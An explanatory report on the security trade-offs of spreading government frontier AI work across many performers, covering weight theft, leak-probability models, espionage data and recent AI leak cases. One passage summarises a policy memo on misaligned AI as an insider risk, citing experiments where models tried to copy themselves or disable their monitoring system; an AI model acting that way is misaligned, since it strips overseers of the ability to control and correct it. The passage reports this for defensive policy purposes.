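# Spreading Frontier AI Work Across Many Performers: Leaks, Oversight, Resilience and Capture

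## What would it mean to spread frontier AI work across many performers?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and the research that produces them. Private companies do most of that research. A government that wants to advance it can concentrate the work in one secured project or pay many companies, universities and national laboratories to do it. An organization paid to do part of a government research program is called a performer. The choice affects how easily secrets leak, how closely anyone can oversee safety, and how well the effort would survive sabotage, an accident or a faction's attempt to take it over.

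### The secrets and who wants them

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone who copies the file can run the model. The research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to keep weights from being stolen. It bases much of its case for protecting weights on the cost of producing them, since a developer must first assemble data, computing power and training methods. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both announced in 2023.

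A thief skips all of that. He needs computing power to run the model, and RAND put the cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). He also needs the architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training, which he may be able to infer from the weights. He can then use the model without the restrictions and monitoring that its developer imposes on customers.

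Weights are bulky, which helps the defender. The largest models fill terabytes, so an unauthorized copy is easier to notice or block, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, lack this protection because they sit in code, documents and people's heads. RAND points out that the architecture alone is small enough to leave in an engineer's memory, and many more people need to know it than need to read all the weights.

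States have reasons to want both weights and insights. Stolen weights immediately give a state a working system for cyber operations, weapons research or industry, at a small fraction of what the developer spent. However, that system loses its advantage as newer models appear. Insights take longer to use because the state still has to find the chips and data, but they also apply to later models.

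How much protection is enough depends on who is trying to get in. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and skill, and then described five security levels to match:

- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professionals who look for easy openings and put moderate effort into any one target.
- SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, meaning people with authorized access who leak, steal or sabotage, deliberately or not.
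- SL4 should stop the ordinary operations of the leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly state intelligence services.
- SL5 could plausibly stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

RAND's assurance is weakest for the highest security level, where "could plausibly" replaces "should". RAND also cautions that its classes of attacker are points on a continuum, so there is no sharp line between the gangs a developer at SL3 can stop and the states it cannot. The scale covers the security of model weights. RAND left the secrecy of architecture, source code and training data outside the study, and protecting insights takes different controls, mostly over who gets to learn what. A performer could reach a high security level for its weights and still lose its methods when a rival hires its staff.

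### Three ways to spread the work

"Many performers" can describe very different arrangements, and the differences matter more for security than the number of names on the payroll.

In **parallel projects**, several organizations each build a complete frontier model. Each added performer brings at least one more full set of weights, on another network, and another staff that knows how to make the whole model.

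In **divided work**, the government splits one program into parts and gives each performer one part. A company might prepare training data while a university studies training methods and a national laboratory tests the result for dangerous abilities. Only one complete model needs to exist, held by whoever puts the parts together. But more organizations have partial knowledge, mostly in the form of insights.

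In **shared access**, one body holds the model and outside performers use it through a controlled interface, sending in questions or data and getting answers back without access to the model file. AI companies already sell access to their models this way. RAND favors copy-resistant interfaces within the developer's own organization as well, because few uses require free access to the full weights. Adding performers adds outside users, who could misuse the model or question it extensively enough to train an imitation. RAND included mimicry of weights among the risks it studied, along with theft and copying.

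So a program with a hundred performers might involve a hundred complete copies of a frontier model, or just one. Real programs also mix the forms. For example, a government could fund two parallel projects, divide the work inside each, and give a few hundred university teams access to the finished models.

### Manhattan or Apollo

The best-known American proposal appeared in the November 2024 annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first item in the commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) calls on Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains, but added the much stronger condition that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

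The commission named two concrete steps. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies, so despite its name, the plan is to pay performers. The secretary of defense would give items the AI industry needs a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets suppliers fill defense orders ahead of others. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, said that the commissioners had approved the report unanimously, which suggests support across party lines for the general direction. But the recommendation sets no budget and doesn't specify whether the companies would build one model together or several in competition, or who would hold the weights at the end.

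Five months later, Chessen and Martell (2025) published the reply that bears most directly on the number of performers, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that the Apollo program is the better model. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat and a fellow at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. By their figures, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, or roughly $100 billion in today's terms. In their account, the programs differed in that the Manhattan Project was a classified military effort with a single product, while Apollo was public and civilian and produced technology for many uses.

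Their case against the Manhattan model has several parts:

- Secret, centralized development would put power in few hands and feed public suspicion. They point to nuclear power, which they think lost the public's trust through its association with the bomb.
- A straight race in scale would play to China's strengths, since China is adding power generation much faster than the United States.
- AGI will not be a "wonder weapon" that decides matters by existing. They expect a general-purpose technology, whose value goes to the country that applies it most widely.
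- Knowledge of how to build these systems has been spreading around the world since 2017, so an attempt to lock it up will probably fail and slow American work as well.

Instead, they want a federal program that spreads AI through schools, health care and small business, funds technical approaches that companies neglect, and invests in safety and security research, shared data and energy supply.

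Chessen and Martell's nuclear comparison is looser than they suggest, because construction costs also did much to stall American reactors. Their most important point here is that AGI knowledge will get out whatever the government does. But they also want models protected from theft as training costs climb, possibly to $100 billion by 2027. These positions are consistent if the government guards model weights and lets insights spread. Chessen and Martell never make that distinction, and their case depends heavily on whether it is workable, since a state that has the insights and enough chips can train its own weights.

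The Manhattan Project and Apollo both used many performers, so the Manhattan-or-Apollo argument is not about whether to use one performer or many. NASA hired Grumman to build the lunar module and North American Aviation to build the command module, and the Manhattan Project relied on industrial firms and universities. In the terms used above, both come closest to divided work under a single authority. They differed in who was allowed to know about the work and who could use the results.

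### How an ARPA-style agency pays for research

The American template for a government that wants many performers is the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, which the Defense Department set up in 1958. It has no laboratories of its own. It hires program managers, typically for a few years each, and gives them wide discretion. A manager picks a technical goal and pays outside teams with a plausible way of reaching it. Often several teams try different approaches to the same problem. The manager sets milestones, moves money toward what works and can end a project early.

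Agencies fund performers through three kinds of agreement. A grant supports research without much direction. A procurement contract buys something specific under extensive rules. The agency and the performer negotiate an "other transaction" largely outside those rules, and agencies use it to attract companies that would not otherwise work for the government.

Early termination is the feature people admire most in this model, though it has a drawback when the subject is sensitive. Ending a project stops the payments, but the people who worked on it keep what they learned when they move to other jobs.

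### The Genesis Mission

The largest current American program to spread AI research money over many performers is the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), in which he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order requires the department to build a platform that combines national-laboratory supercomputers, cloud computing, federal scientific data and AI models, and to work on it with companies and universities.

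In March 2026 the Department of Energy offered outside teams $293.76 million for projects on 21 topics, from nuclear energy to chip design. Under its call, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), no institution can apply alone. A small first-phase team needs partners from at least two of three groups: national laboratories or scientific user facilities, industry, and universities and nonprofits.

The terms resemble ARPA's in many ways. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), a first-phase team gets between $500,000 and $750,000 for nine months to show that AI improves a particular piece of research. At six months the department makes a go/no-go decision. Only a small fraction of teams will win three-year second-phase awards, which the department estimates at $6 million to $15 million each, and the remaining projects end. The department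 makes all awards under its other-transaction authority. It either pays a fixed price as the team reaches each milestone or reimburses costs on terms close to those of a federal grant, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026), a law firm's guide for applicants.

On July 22, 2026, the Department of Energy announced that it had selected 278 projects with 342 participating institutions (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). They divide as follows.

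| | Projects led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofit organizations | 4 | 13 |
| Other | – | 14 |

Companies are thus the largest group of participants, but they lead only about one project in fifteen. The department called the response the largest to any funding opportunity in its history but did not say how many teams applied. Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, puts the number of applications at more than 5,000, which would mean that fewer than 6 percent succeeded. Selected teams were also not guaranteed an award, since the department kept the right to cancel during negotiations.

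Huxiu also reports that the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expects about a tenth of the projects to reach the second phase. If the director is right, around 250 teams will leave the program within about a year of joining. Huxiu adds that some scientists think nine months is too short for basic research and fear that teams will chase quick results.

Genesis pays for AI in science, not for the training of frontier models. The White House order refers to "scientific" and "domain-specific" foundation models, meaning large models trained on data from a field such as materials or biology. A first-phase award is also less than 1 percent of the training cost that RAND cites for GPT-4, a model now more than three years old. One award is larger, at $60 million over three years. Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026) identifies it as Prometheus, a project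 under Idaho National Laboratory to halve the development time and running costs of reactors. The same article cites a White House figure of $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission, so the July projects account for a small part of the total.

The Transformational AI Models Consortium sounds closer to the frontier. Inside Government Contracts describes it as part of an earlier $320 million investment and says it is meant to build and deploy "self-improving AI models". The follow-on partnerships the department has announced for such models are intended for microelectronics and energy technology.

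The teams depend on others for the most capable general models. The Department of Energy promises them supercomputer time and "advanced AI models and software made available through industry partners" on the mission's platform. In the terms used above, Genesis is many small, separate projects plus shared access to models that companies have already built, and it adds no complete copies of a frontier model.

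Its security rules suit a program of that kind. The White House order requires the platform to meet classification, supply-chain and federal cybersecurity standards. Outside collaborators must follow "uniform and stringent" controls on data access, comply with export rules and pass vetting before they use the mission's resources. The Institute for Law & AI observes that the order cites no regulations, new or existing, for these requirements, which leaves the Department of Energy to write the working standards. Flexible agreements complicate that job. The department warned applicants that when it uses its other-transaction authority, the call's administrative provisions may not apply to a performer or its subcontractors.

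The program is fairly open about who can take part. The Department of Energy does not require researchers to be citizens or permanent residents, only to have the legal right to do the work where they do it. Foreign institutions may join a team but not lead one, and a team that wants a foreign subrecipient is expected to show that no American partner has the same abilities. Applicants must also disclose their foreign connections. Japan has joined the mission as its first international partner, in a $1 billion agreement. The Department of Energy is also releasing some models for science with open weights, which anyone can download. Theft is not a concern for those models because, as RAND notes, guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it.

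## How does the risk of a leak grow with the number of people and organizations?

Each added performer brings more people who know secrets and more computers that store them, and a secret can leak through either. Basic probability theory gives a first estimate of how fast the risk grows.

### The basic formula

Suppose N people hold a secret, and each has the same chance p of leaking it in a given year, whatever the others do. One person keeps the secret for the year with probability 1 − p. If the people act independently, these probabilities multiply, so all N keep it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one of them leaks is the remainder:

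1 − (1 − p)^N

Organizations add a risk of their own, because a hacker who gets into a network may not need any employee's help. Let q be the yearly chance that someone breaks into a given organization and takes the secret, and K the number of organizations that hold it. The secret survives only if every person keeps it and every network holds, so the chance of a leak becomes:

1 − (1 − p)^N × (1 − q)^K

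Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.1 percent and q is 5 percent. In one organization with 300 people, the probability that nobody leaks in a given year is 0.74, and the probability that the network isn't breached is 0.95. Multiplying them gives 0.70, so the chance of a leak is 30 percent a year. The table shows how that chance changes as the program grows.

| Organizations | People in each | Chance that someone leaks | Chance of a break-in | Chance of either |
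|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 26% | 5% | 30% |
| 10 | 30 | 26% | 40% | 56% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 63% | 5% | 65% |
| 10 | 100 | 63% | 40% | 78% |

Spreading the same 300 people over ten organizations raises the risk of a leak from 30 to 56 percent, entirely because there are ten networks to break into. Adding people to those ten organizations, from 30 to 100 in each, raises the risk further, to 78 percent.

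With these numbers, each extra organization adds as much risk as about 51 extra people. If p were ten times lower, each would add as much risk as more than 500 people, and the number of performers would matter much more than their size. So a government needs at least rough estimates of both p and q before it can tell whether to limit the number of performers or the number of staff.

The risk also compounds over time, so a 30 percent chance of a leak each year becomes an 83 percent chance of at least one leak over five years. This is less worrying for model weights, which become outdated quickly, than for algorithmic insights.

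The formula counts leaks without regard to their size. Any one of the ten break-ins could yield a full set of weights if the projects run in parallel, whereas most would yield only a fragment if the work is divided.

### How often do people talk?

The best-known attempt to put a number on p comes from the study of conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure could have stayed secret, given how many people would have had to know. He treated exposure as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that occur independently at some average rate. If the rate is φ exposures a year and stays constant, the chance L that the secret has come out after t years is:

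L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes used 1 − (1 − p)^N, the first formula above, for φ. Oddly, this means the chance of exposure in any single year can't exceed 63 percent, however many people know, because φ can't exceed 1. This limit has a negligible effect for a few thousand people and a leak rate as low as the one he settled on.

He estimated p from three secrets that came out. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and solved for p.

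| Secret | Who exposed it | People counted | Years kept | p, per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the National Security Agency's internet surveillance | Edward Snowden, 2013 | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | Peter Buxtun, 1972 | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | Frederic Whitehurst, 1998 | 500 | 6 | 245 |

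Grimes deliberately made these estimates low by counting too many people, which spreads one leak over a bigger group and lowers p. The 30,000 is the agency's whole staff, most of whom presumably knew nothing about PRISM, and the 6,700 is a modern count of officers across the entire Public Health Service. He then used the smallest of the three values, about four in a million, to favor the conspirators. Even so, he found that a group has to stay below roughly 2,500 people to keep the chance of exposure under 5 percent for five years.

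Someone planning a secret program has the opposite interest, which is to avoid underestimating the risk. Four in a million per person per year is the lowest leak rate Grimes's data allow. At that rate, a program of 1,000 people has a 0.4 percent chance of a leak each year. At the FBI rate, the chance is about 22 percent.

Three days after the paper appeared, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, that the formula for L works only if φ stays constant. Grimes had also applied it to groups that shrink as members die or leave, multiplying the whole elapsed time by the rate at the end. As a result, his curve for 5,000 aging conspirators rose to a 38 percent chance of exposure after 29 years and then fell, even though the chance that a secret has ever come out can't fall over time.

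Grimes agreed within hours, and in his *Correction* (2016) he replaced the multiplication with an integral, which adds up the rate over every moment from the start:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt)

The corrected curves always rise. His results for groups of constant size didn't change, because for them the two formulas are identical.

The correction matters because research programs rarely stay the same size. Suppose a program starts with 100 people who know the secret and adds 100 a year until it reaches 1,000 in the tenth year. By the end of that year, they have held the secret for a total of 5,500 person-years. The uncorrected formula would count all 1,000 people from the beginning, giving 10,000 person-years and nearly doubling the estimated risk. For a shrinking group, it would underestimate the risk. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*,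 used the corrected form for a growing group. He estimated that a hoax run by about 53,000 public health staff would take 171 weeks to reach an even chance of exposure. Adding the rapidly growing number of scientists who published on the virus cut this to 50 weeks.

The correction did not fix the weakest part of the work, the data. Another commenter in the thread, Martin Robbins, objected that one of the three estimates is more than 50 times the other two and that nobody could derive a general value from so few cases. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a philosophical critique, calls the study seriously flawed and raises the deeper problem that nobody knows how many secrets people successfully keep. Grimes had conceded that relying on exposed secrets could push his estimate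 too high, but he expected his inflated headcounts to more than offset this.

### Whistleblowers and spies

Even a perfect estimate from these cases would measure the risk of whistleblowing rather than espionage. Snowden, Buxtun and Whitehurst revealed practices that they considered wrong, and they meant the public to find out. A spy's customer wants the leak to stay hidden, so it may never be counted. A foreign intelligence service can also look for the one employee in a thousand who has debts or a grievance, and then make an offer. Grimes left outsiders out of his model, so it has no equivalent of q. A rate fitted to whistleblowing therefore probably understates the risk from espionage. However, a scandal gives insiders a reason to talk that ordinary secret research does not, which would tend to make the fitted rate too high.

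The best public data on spies come from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the Defense Department set up in 1986 after the Navy radioman John Walker was found to have sold secrets for about 20 years. Herbig (2017), *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, used its database to describe 209 Americans who committed espionage or closely related offenses. Of these, 67 began in 1990 or later, and 37 of those held a security clearance when they started.

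Herbig gives no rate, but the counts allow a rough estimate. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*, about 4.25 million people held clearances in 2015. Thirty-seven cases in 26 years works out to about 1 in 3 million clearance holders a year. For Top Secret clearances, with 26 known offenders and 1.36 million holders, the rate is about 1 in 1.4 million. The Cato Institute (2021) puts the yearly chance that a native-born American commits espionage and is identified at 1 in 13.1 million, so clearance holders are identified as spies about four times as often. Greater access or closer scrutiny could explain the difference.

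These rates are lower than Grimes's four in a million, by a factor of about 12 for clearance holders as a whole. So the record of known spies doesn't confirm the belief that his number is too low for espionage. That belief has to rest on the spies nobody has caught and on how hard foreign services would try to get this secret.

The risk for frontier AI is probably higher than the known rate of espionage among clearance holders, for two reasons. First, Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly cases that authorities haven't made public and others they haven't uncovered. Walter Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years before they were caught. Second, most of the 4.25 million clearance holders have nothing for which a foreign service would mount a major operation, but everyone with access to a frontier model's weights does. No one has the data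 to estimate how much higher the risk is. The 0.1 percent used in the worked example is about 3,000 times the known rate of espionage among clearance holders. It also covers carelessness and loose talk, but it's still a pessimistic assumption.

Herbig's data also suggest that N is easy to undercount, because people who aren't currently on the access list can leak too. Across the whole period, 62 offenders had no clearance when they began. About a third of them worked with an accomplice who had access, often a spouse or friend, and 10 relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see.

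A government can reduce N for weights by closing accounts, provided nobody has made a copy. For algorithmic insights, N includes everyone who has ever learned them, so it doesn't shrink when a program drops most of its teams, as the Genesis Mission may do.

Contractors made up 21 percent of the offenders who began offending after 1990, compared with 11 percent in the 1980s. Herbig thinks this likely reflects the government's heavy hiring of contractors after the September 11 attacks. If so, the rise fits the formula, in which a bigger group produces more leaks, and isn't evidence that contractors are less trustworthy than civil servants.

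### When leaks are not independent

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if leaks by different people or organizations are independent. In practice, leaks often have common causes.

Spies sometimes recruit people they know. Of the 27 recruited offenders since 1990, foreign intelligence services recruited 16, and friends or relatives recruited the other 11. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* found an even closer split in earlier cases, with 29 recruited by foreign services and 24 by family or friends. Marta Velazquez, who spied for Cuba, recruited her friend Ana Montes in graduate school, and Montes later became the top Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Because of such clusters, a given number of leakers will be in fewer places than the formula implies. A particular program is therefore a little more likely to have no leakers, but a leak that does happen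 is likely to be worse.

Shared suppliers work the same way for organizations. Suppose ten performers each have a 5 percent chance of a break-in. If the chances are independent, there is a 40 percent chance of at least one break-in. If the whole risk instead comes from a cloud provider they all use, the chance of any break-in is only 5 percent, but the thief gets into all ten. If all ten hold the same secret, the shared provider is better, because the first theft does nearly all the damage. If they hold ten different secrets, the shared provider makes a theft less likely but exposes all ten secrets at once. The provider is also a richer target than any single performer, so its chance of a break-in is probably higher than 5 percent.

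Performers also differ in how well they protect themselves. If nine organizations each have a 1 percent chance of a break-in and a tenth has a 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one break-in is 27 percent. Without the tenth organization, it is 9 percent. A government would probably report the average level of security across performers, which would hide how much of the risk comes from the weakest one.

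The problem gets worse when the attacker can choose its target. The formula treats each organization's yearly risk as independent, but a foreign service surveys the performers and concentrates on the one with the poorest defenses. If it can run only a few serious operations a year, adding performers may not increase the number of attempts, but it gives the service more chances to find a poorly defended one. Similarly, a bigger staff is more likely to include someone with money troubles, and money was a motive for 28 percent of the offenders who began after 1990.

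AI systems now have some of this access too. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memo from the research organization Apollo Research, that the government should treat AI models with access to classified networks as potential insiders. A model could leak information or commit sabotage by mistake, or because it pursues a goal that nobody intended. They cite experiments in which models tried to copy themselves or disable the system that monitored them, but caution that behavior in artificial tests doesn't necessarily carry over to real use. Their main complaint is that most federal insider-threat rules define an insider as a person, so vetting and monitoring may not cover AI models.

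It's not clear how to count these systems in the formula. A performer might run a thousand copies of one model as agents, programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy. The copies have identical weights, so a flaw that leads one to leak could lead the others to leak in similar circumstances. They are closer to one insider working in a thousand places than to a thousand separate insiders. If every performer in a program buys the same model, every organization has the same flaw. Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing in the setting where a model will work, continuous monitoring, and controls that would hold even if a model evaded both.

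### Fewer people who can copy the weights

Even a small chance that each person leaks severely limits how many people can have direct access to weights. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking in a year, a developer that wants to keep this part of the risk below 1 percent can give access to only ten people, and one that accepts 5 percent can give it to about 50. AI companies employ far more researchers than that, and those researchers need to run models constantly to do their jobs.

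The copy-resistant interfaces that RAND favors reduce the conflict, since a researcher behind one can run and test the model but can't take a copy. Suppose a thousand researchers work this way and 20 engineers manage the file of weights. For theft of the weights, N is then closer to 20 than to 1,000, and the yearly chance that at least one person leaks them drops from 63 percent to 2 percent. A developer could also split the file among several custodians, so that no one person holds a usable copy. RAND's interviewees disagreed significantly on some questions, and RAND warns that not all of them support every recommendation in its study.

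Shared access extends this protection to outside performers, unless a flaw in the interface lets a user extract the weights. It protects insights much less, because the researchers who improve the model have to know how it works. N is still 1,000 for that secret.

### One big project or several smaller ones

So far the formula favors fewer organizations and fewer people, but a government that merges several projects might not end up with fewer people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, divides the attack surface (all the points where an attacker could get in) into two parts. One part, which includes security systems, grows with the number of projects, and the other, which includes staff and buildings, grows with total size. A single project much bigger than the separate ones combined could therefore be easier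 to get into.

Hadshar illustrates this by comparing three laboratories of 100 people each with a national project of 1,000 that the government sets up to beat China. With the invented probabilities from the start of this section, the chance of a leak each year is 36 percent for the three laboratories and 65 percent for the national project. The risks would be equal if the national project had about 400 people. Better security would help the national project, and Forethought expects it to have access to the best the government can provide. But even if that halved the chance that each person leaks and cut the chance of a break-in to 1 percent, the project's risk would still be 40 percent. Which option is riskier therefore depends on whether centralizing comes with a lot of hiring, which is plausible because the most likely reason to centralize is to go faster.

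Hadshar and Davidson also argue that a single national project would show China that the United States considers this technology decisive. China might then try harder to steal the weights, and try earlier, before the project had time to build its defenses. In the formula, lowering K would raise both p and q.

One critic replied that the incentive to steal depends on how capable a model is, and that a fair comparison would hold capability constant. Hadshar tentatively answered that centralizing would still strengthen the incentive, because China would have more reason to believe that the United States was seeking dominance. That seems reasonable, but it is a guess about how China would interpret centralization, and the leading AI companies are already obvious targets. Forethought calls the net effect on theft unclear. It thinks centralizing is more likely to stop weaker thieves, by making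 the weights harder to reach, than to stop China, which has the means and the strongest motive.

The most direct objection was that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, so they can't come close to the security of a single project. In the formula, they are slightly less secure than the weakest one, since the stronger projects add some risk too. Hadshar agreed that a single project would probably be more secure. But she thought the right test was whether each project is secure enough for the danger its models pose, and that several projects could pass it. She expected that the US government could bring two to five projects up to SL4 and maybe SL5, the levels RAND designed against state intelligence services.

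This was her personal expectation about a handful of projects, and it doesn't apply to a program that entrusts secrets to 342 institutions, the number in the Genesis Mission. If each institution had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a break-in a year, one-fiftieth of the chance in the worked example, the chance of at least one break-in would still be 29 percent a year.

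## How have AI secrets leaked so far?

The leak formula requires estimates of how often people and organizations leak, and too few AI leaks are publicly known to make those estimates. The known cases do show how the secrets got out. Nine cases between 2022 and October 2026 are documented well enough to compare, though one is still only an allegation in a lawsuit.

### Weights that approved outsiders passed on

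In the two best-known leaks of complete language models, the developer had already given the weights to outsiders. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed to noncommercial use. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. Anyone could then download them, and Meta could not take them back. Meta let almost anyone download the next version, released in July 2023, for free.

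A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way in January 2024, when a compressed copy appeared on a public website. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it and that it was an older model.

Neither developer had guarded these files closely, since both were handing them out to win users. The speed of the LLaMA leak is therefore weak evidence of how long a government program could protect weights it considered dangerous. But in both cases an outside recipient already had the file, so the leak bypassed the developer's own defenses.

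### An engineer who copied files for a year

An insider committed the best-documented theft. Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and the network cards that connect them. The department's list of stolen secrets doesn't include model weights.

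Ding was looking for a way to use the material while he copied it. Around June 2022 he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that prosecutors also said an intern used Ding's identification card at Google while Ding was in China, to make it look as if he was at the office.

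It's hard to say how much of what he took was important. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites a count of about 14,000 pages, of which only 105 contained trade secrets. It also reports the defense's argument that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material. The jury rejected that as a defense, but if it was accurate, a very large number of people could have leaked these secrets.

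In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on August 20. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts, above the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The State Department has also sanctioned Ding's business network, and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

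The judge's August ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding copied files for about 11 months, and prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, nearly two years after he began. A competent spy in the same job might have done much better. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the National Security Agency began requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk work with sensitive data, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. A similar rule would have made it harder for Ding to act alone, though it would slow engineers who use such files every day.

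The case also shows a gap in the espionage statistics. Ding had planned to build a business in China on an American company's secrets, but a count of convicted spies would miss him because no spying conviction stands against him.

### One vendor, several developers

AI companies buy much of their training data from outside suppliers. Mercor, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce it. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

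Hackers reached Mercor indirectly in March 2026. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) traces the breach to a group called TeamPCP, which planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The group had obtained a maintainer's credentials through an earlier attack on a security scanner. The infected versions were available for about 40 minutes, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

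According to court filings and the hackers themselves, the hackers took about four terabytes of data, including 939 gigabytes of source code and the identity documents of people who had worked for Mercor. The hackers were trying to sell the data, so they had a reason to exaggerate. AI companies worried that Mercor's files could reveal how they choose and label training data, which is part of how they train their models. Nobody has publicly confirmed that the hackers got this information. Mercor's spokeswoman declined to say whether anyone had accessed or misused customers' data, according to Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor*.

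Meta reportedly suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects going. Within a week of the attack, plaintiffs in a class action accused Mercor of failing to protect the personal data of more than 40,000 people.

Mercor is an example of a shared supplier whose failure exposes several organizations at once. Four competing developers had kept their methods from one another, but all four had given work to Mercor. Adding performers to a government program could create many more such overlaps. The Next Web cites an estimate that LiteLLM is in 36 percent of cloud environments, so a program with a hundred performers would probably include dozens that use it.

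Employees of a vendor can leak too. In September 2025 Scale AI, a data supplier backed by Meta, sued Mercor for trade secret theft, alleging that former Scale executive Eugene Ling downloaded more than 100 confidential documents and shared them with Mercor, his new employer. Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025) says the documents included strategies about a large customer. Those sound more like commercial information than research secrets. The claim is also one side's account in a lawsuit between rivals, but if it's true, the customer's information ended up with a company the customer may not have chosen to trust.

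### A restricted model that outsiders used on its first day

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws and writes code to exploit them. The company withheld it from general release and offered access to 12 launch partners (counting Anthropic itself) and about 40 other organizations so they could strengthen their systems first. These organizations could use the model but didn't receive its weights.

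Members of a private group on the chat service Discord were using Mythos the same day, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). One person involved worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group figured out where the model was hosted. Bloomberg reported the access on April 21, when the group was still using the model. The members reportedly said they were acting out of curiosity, and there were no reports that they had used the model for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access extended beyond one vendor's environment.

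The Mercor breach may have contributed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, wrote that the group guessed the location, helped by information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. If so, a breach at one supplier helped outsiders get in through another within 11 days. The connection is uncertain because The Next Web attributes the guess to the group's familiarity with Anthropic's other models and doesn't mention Mercor.

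David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He said that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that each new company made a leak more likely. That reasoning, which the leak formula also uses, doesn't quite fit this case. None of the reports say that an approved company was responsible. The leak came through one of Anthropic's own suppliers, whose staff might not appear in a count of the model's approved users.

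Lindner also argued that if a random chat group could get in, China already had. That's plausible but unproven, and using Mythos through a vendor gives someone much less than having its weights would. Anthropic still held the weights and could cut off the users once it found them, while Meta had no way to stop people from running LLaMA.

The group's members seem to have been amateurs, but the contractor had authorized access, and protection against insiders starts only at SL3. A vendor can therefore keep out ordinary hackers and still not be secure enough to hold a restricted model.

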